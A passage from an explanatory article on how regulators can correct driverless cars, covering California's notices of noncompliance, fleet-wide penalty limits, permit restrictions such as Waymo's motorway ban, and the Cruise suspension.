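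Koopman suggests that NHTSA expand the federal vehicle standards to include tests for high-risk rules, such as stopping for school buses, red lights and level crossings. He accepts that a road test can't prove a car safe, but it would keep clearly incapable cars off the road. It would also give NHTSA firmer grounds for demanding a recall if a car passed the test and then failed in traffic.

The wider industry learns more from an NTSB investigation than from a recall, because the board looks for every contributing cause and addresses recommendations to companies, schools and regulators. However, the board is slow and cannot enforce its recommendations. Koopman expected its final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months, and notes that the board has rated several of NHTSA's responses to earlier recommendations unacceptable.

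### Notices of noncompliance

Police can ticket a driver who illegally passes a school bus. The driver pays a fine, collects points on their licence and may eventually lose it. For a driverless car, the nearest equivalent in California is a notice of noncompliance. Jonathan Groveman of the DMV explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the new notices go to the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

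California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Any peace officer who sees an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice, and may tell the car's remote operator about it.
2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers or hands it to a company employee at the scene. If the officer didn't stop the car, the notice goes to the company's address.
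3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer believed the driving put others at risk and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates where necessary.

The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company forwards a notice late. It can do the same if the company fails to correct the driving, according to a DMV statement quoted by Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The DMV's memo does not set the number of notices at which a company would lose its permit.

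Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that this is an indirect form of enforcement, without fines or licence points. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, compares it to how regulators control a power plant. A plant that breaks the terms of its permit gets a notice of violation and may have to shut down, while a person who pollutes their back garden gets a citation.

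A large company would probably learn very little from small fines. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totalling $65,065, or about $110 each. The company can treat that as a cost of picking up passengers. A notice is more useful to its engineers because it identifies a manoeuvre that an officer thought illegal. They can find the recording, work out whether the car missed a sign or ranked a rule too low, and test new software on the same scene.

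Notices are a poor basis for comparing companies unless somebody adjusts them for miles driven and level of policing. If company A receives 40 notices over 20 million miles and company B receives 10 over 2 million, A has two per million miles and B has five. B's rate may be higher only because it drives in a district with more traffic police. Officers will miss most violations by either company, so the DMV would learn more by checking the notices against the cars' own records.

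### Points for a whole fleet

Koopman would give fleets something like a driver's penalty points, so that repeated dangerous driving would force a company to stop operating or leave certain places. He observes that a person who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, but state regulators did not visibly penalise Waymo.

Comparing a fleet with a human driver requires some adjustment, because a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 300 years to cover the distance Waymo's fleet covers in a week. If officials applied an individual driver's violation limits to a whole fleet, every large company would lose its permit, however well its cars drove, but scaling those limits to mileage would allow a large fleet hundreds of serious violations.

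Officials could set different limits for different violations. For minor ones, such as stopping briefly in a loading bay, a limit per million miles makes sense. For a repeated failure that endangers people, such as passing a school bus that has its signals on, the limit could be a small fixed number for the whole fleet. Once the fleet reached that limit, the cars would have to avoid the situation until the company showed that its repair worked.

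### Restricting or suspending a permit

California's motorway ban on Waymo works roughly this way, because it applies only to the kind of road where the cars kept driving into construction zones. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with the number of earlier incursions.

Waymo is still testing on motorways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV will review Waymo's evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not announced how much it wants. If the old software entered one closed zone in every 2,000 it passed, Waymo's cars would need to pass about 6,000 without entering any to show an improvement. Forty test cars that each pass five zones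 a day would pass that many in 30 days.

Waymo should count a pass as clean only if the car would have stayed out of the zone without help. When a specialist takes the wheel early, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. If they discard such cases, the test results will overstate how well the car drove.

Suspending the whole permit is the most severe sanction. In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. A suspension protects the public immediately, but it ends the trips the cars were making safely and stops the developer from logging driverless miles with improved software.

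| Correction | Immediate effect | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for a human driver | Fine and points | Nothing, unless the driver works for it |
| Notice of noncompliance | The DMV reviews the incident | Which manoeuvre an officer thought illegal |
| Software recall | Every affected car gets the update | The cause, if the company has found it |
| Limit on roads, speed, weather or fleet size | The cars avoid the danger | Which fault it must fix to win back the service |
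| Permit suspension | All driverless service stops | That the regulator no longer trusts its cars or its management |

Limiting where and when the cars could run would have been the best response to the school bus failures. It would have kept the cars away from stopped buses while Waymo worked on the software, and most passengers would hardly have noticed. In Austin, Waymo made the decision itself and kept driving. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should help make such decisions. A city and a company could agree on limits before a service opens. They could agree, for example, that a second school bus violation in one term will keep the cars off bus routes at school times until they complete 6,000 clean encounters with school buses while carrying safety drivers.
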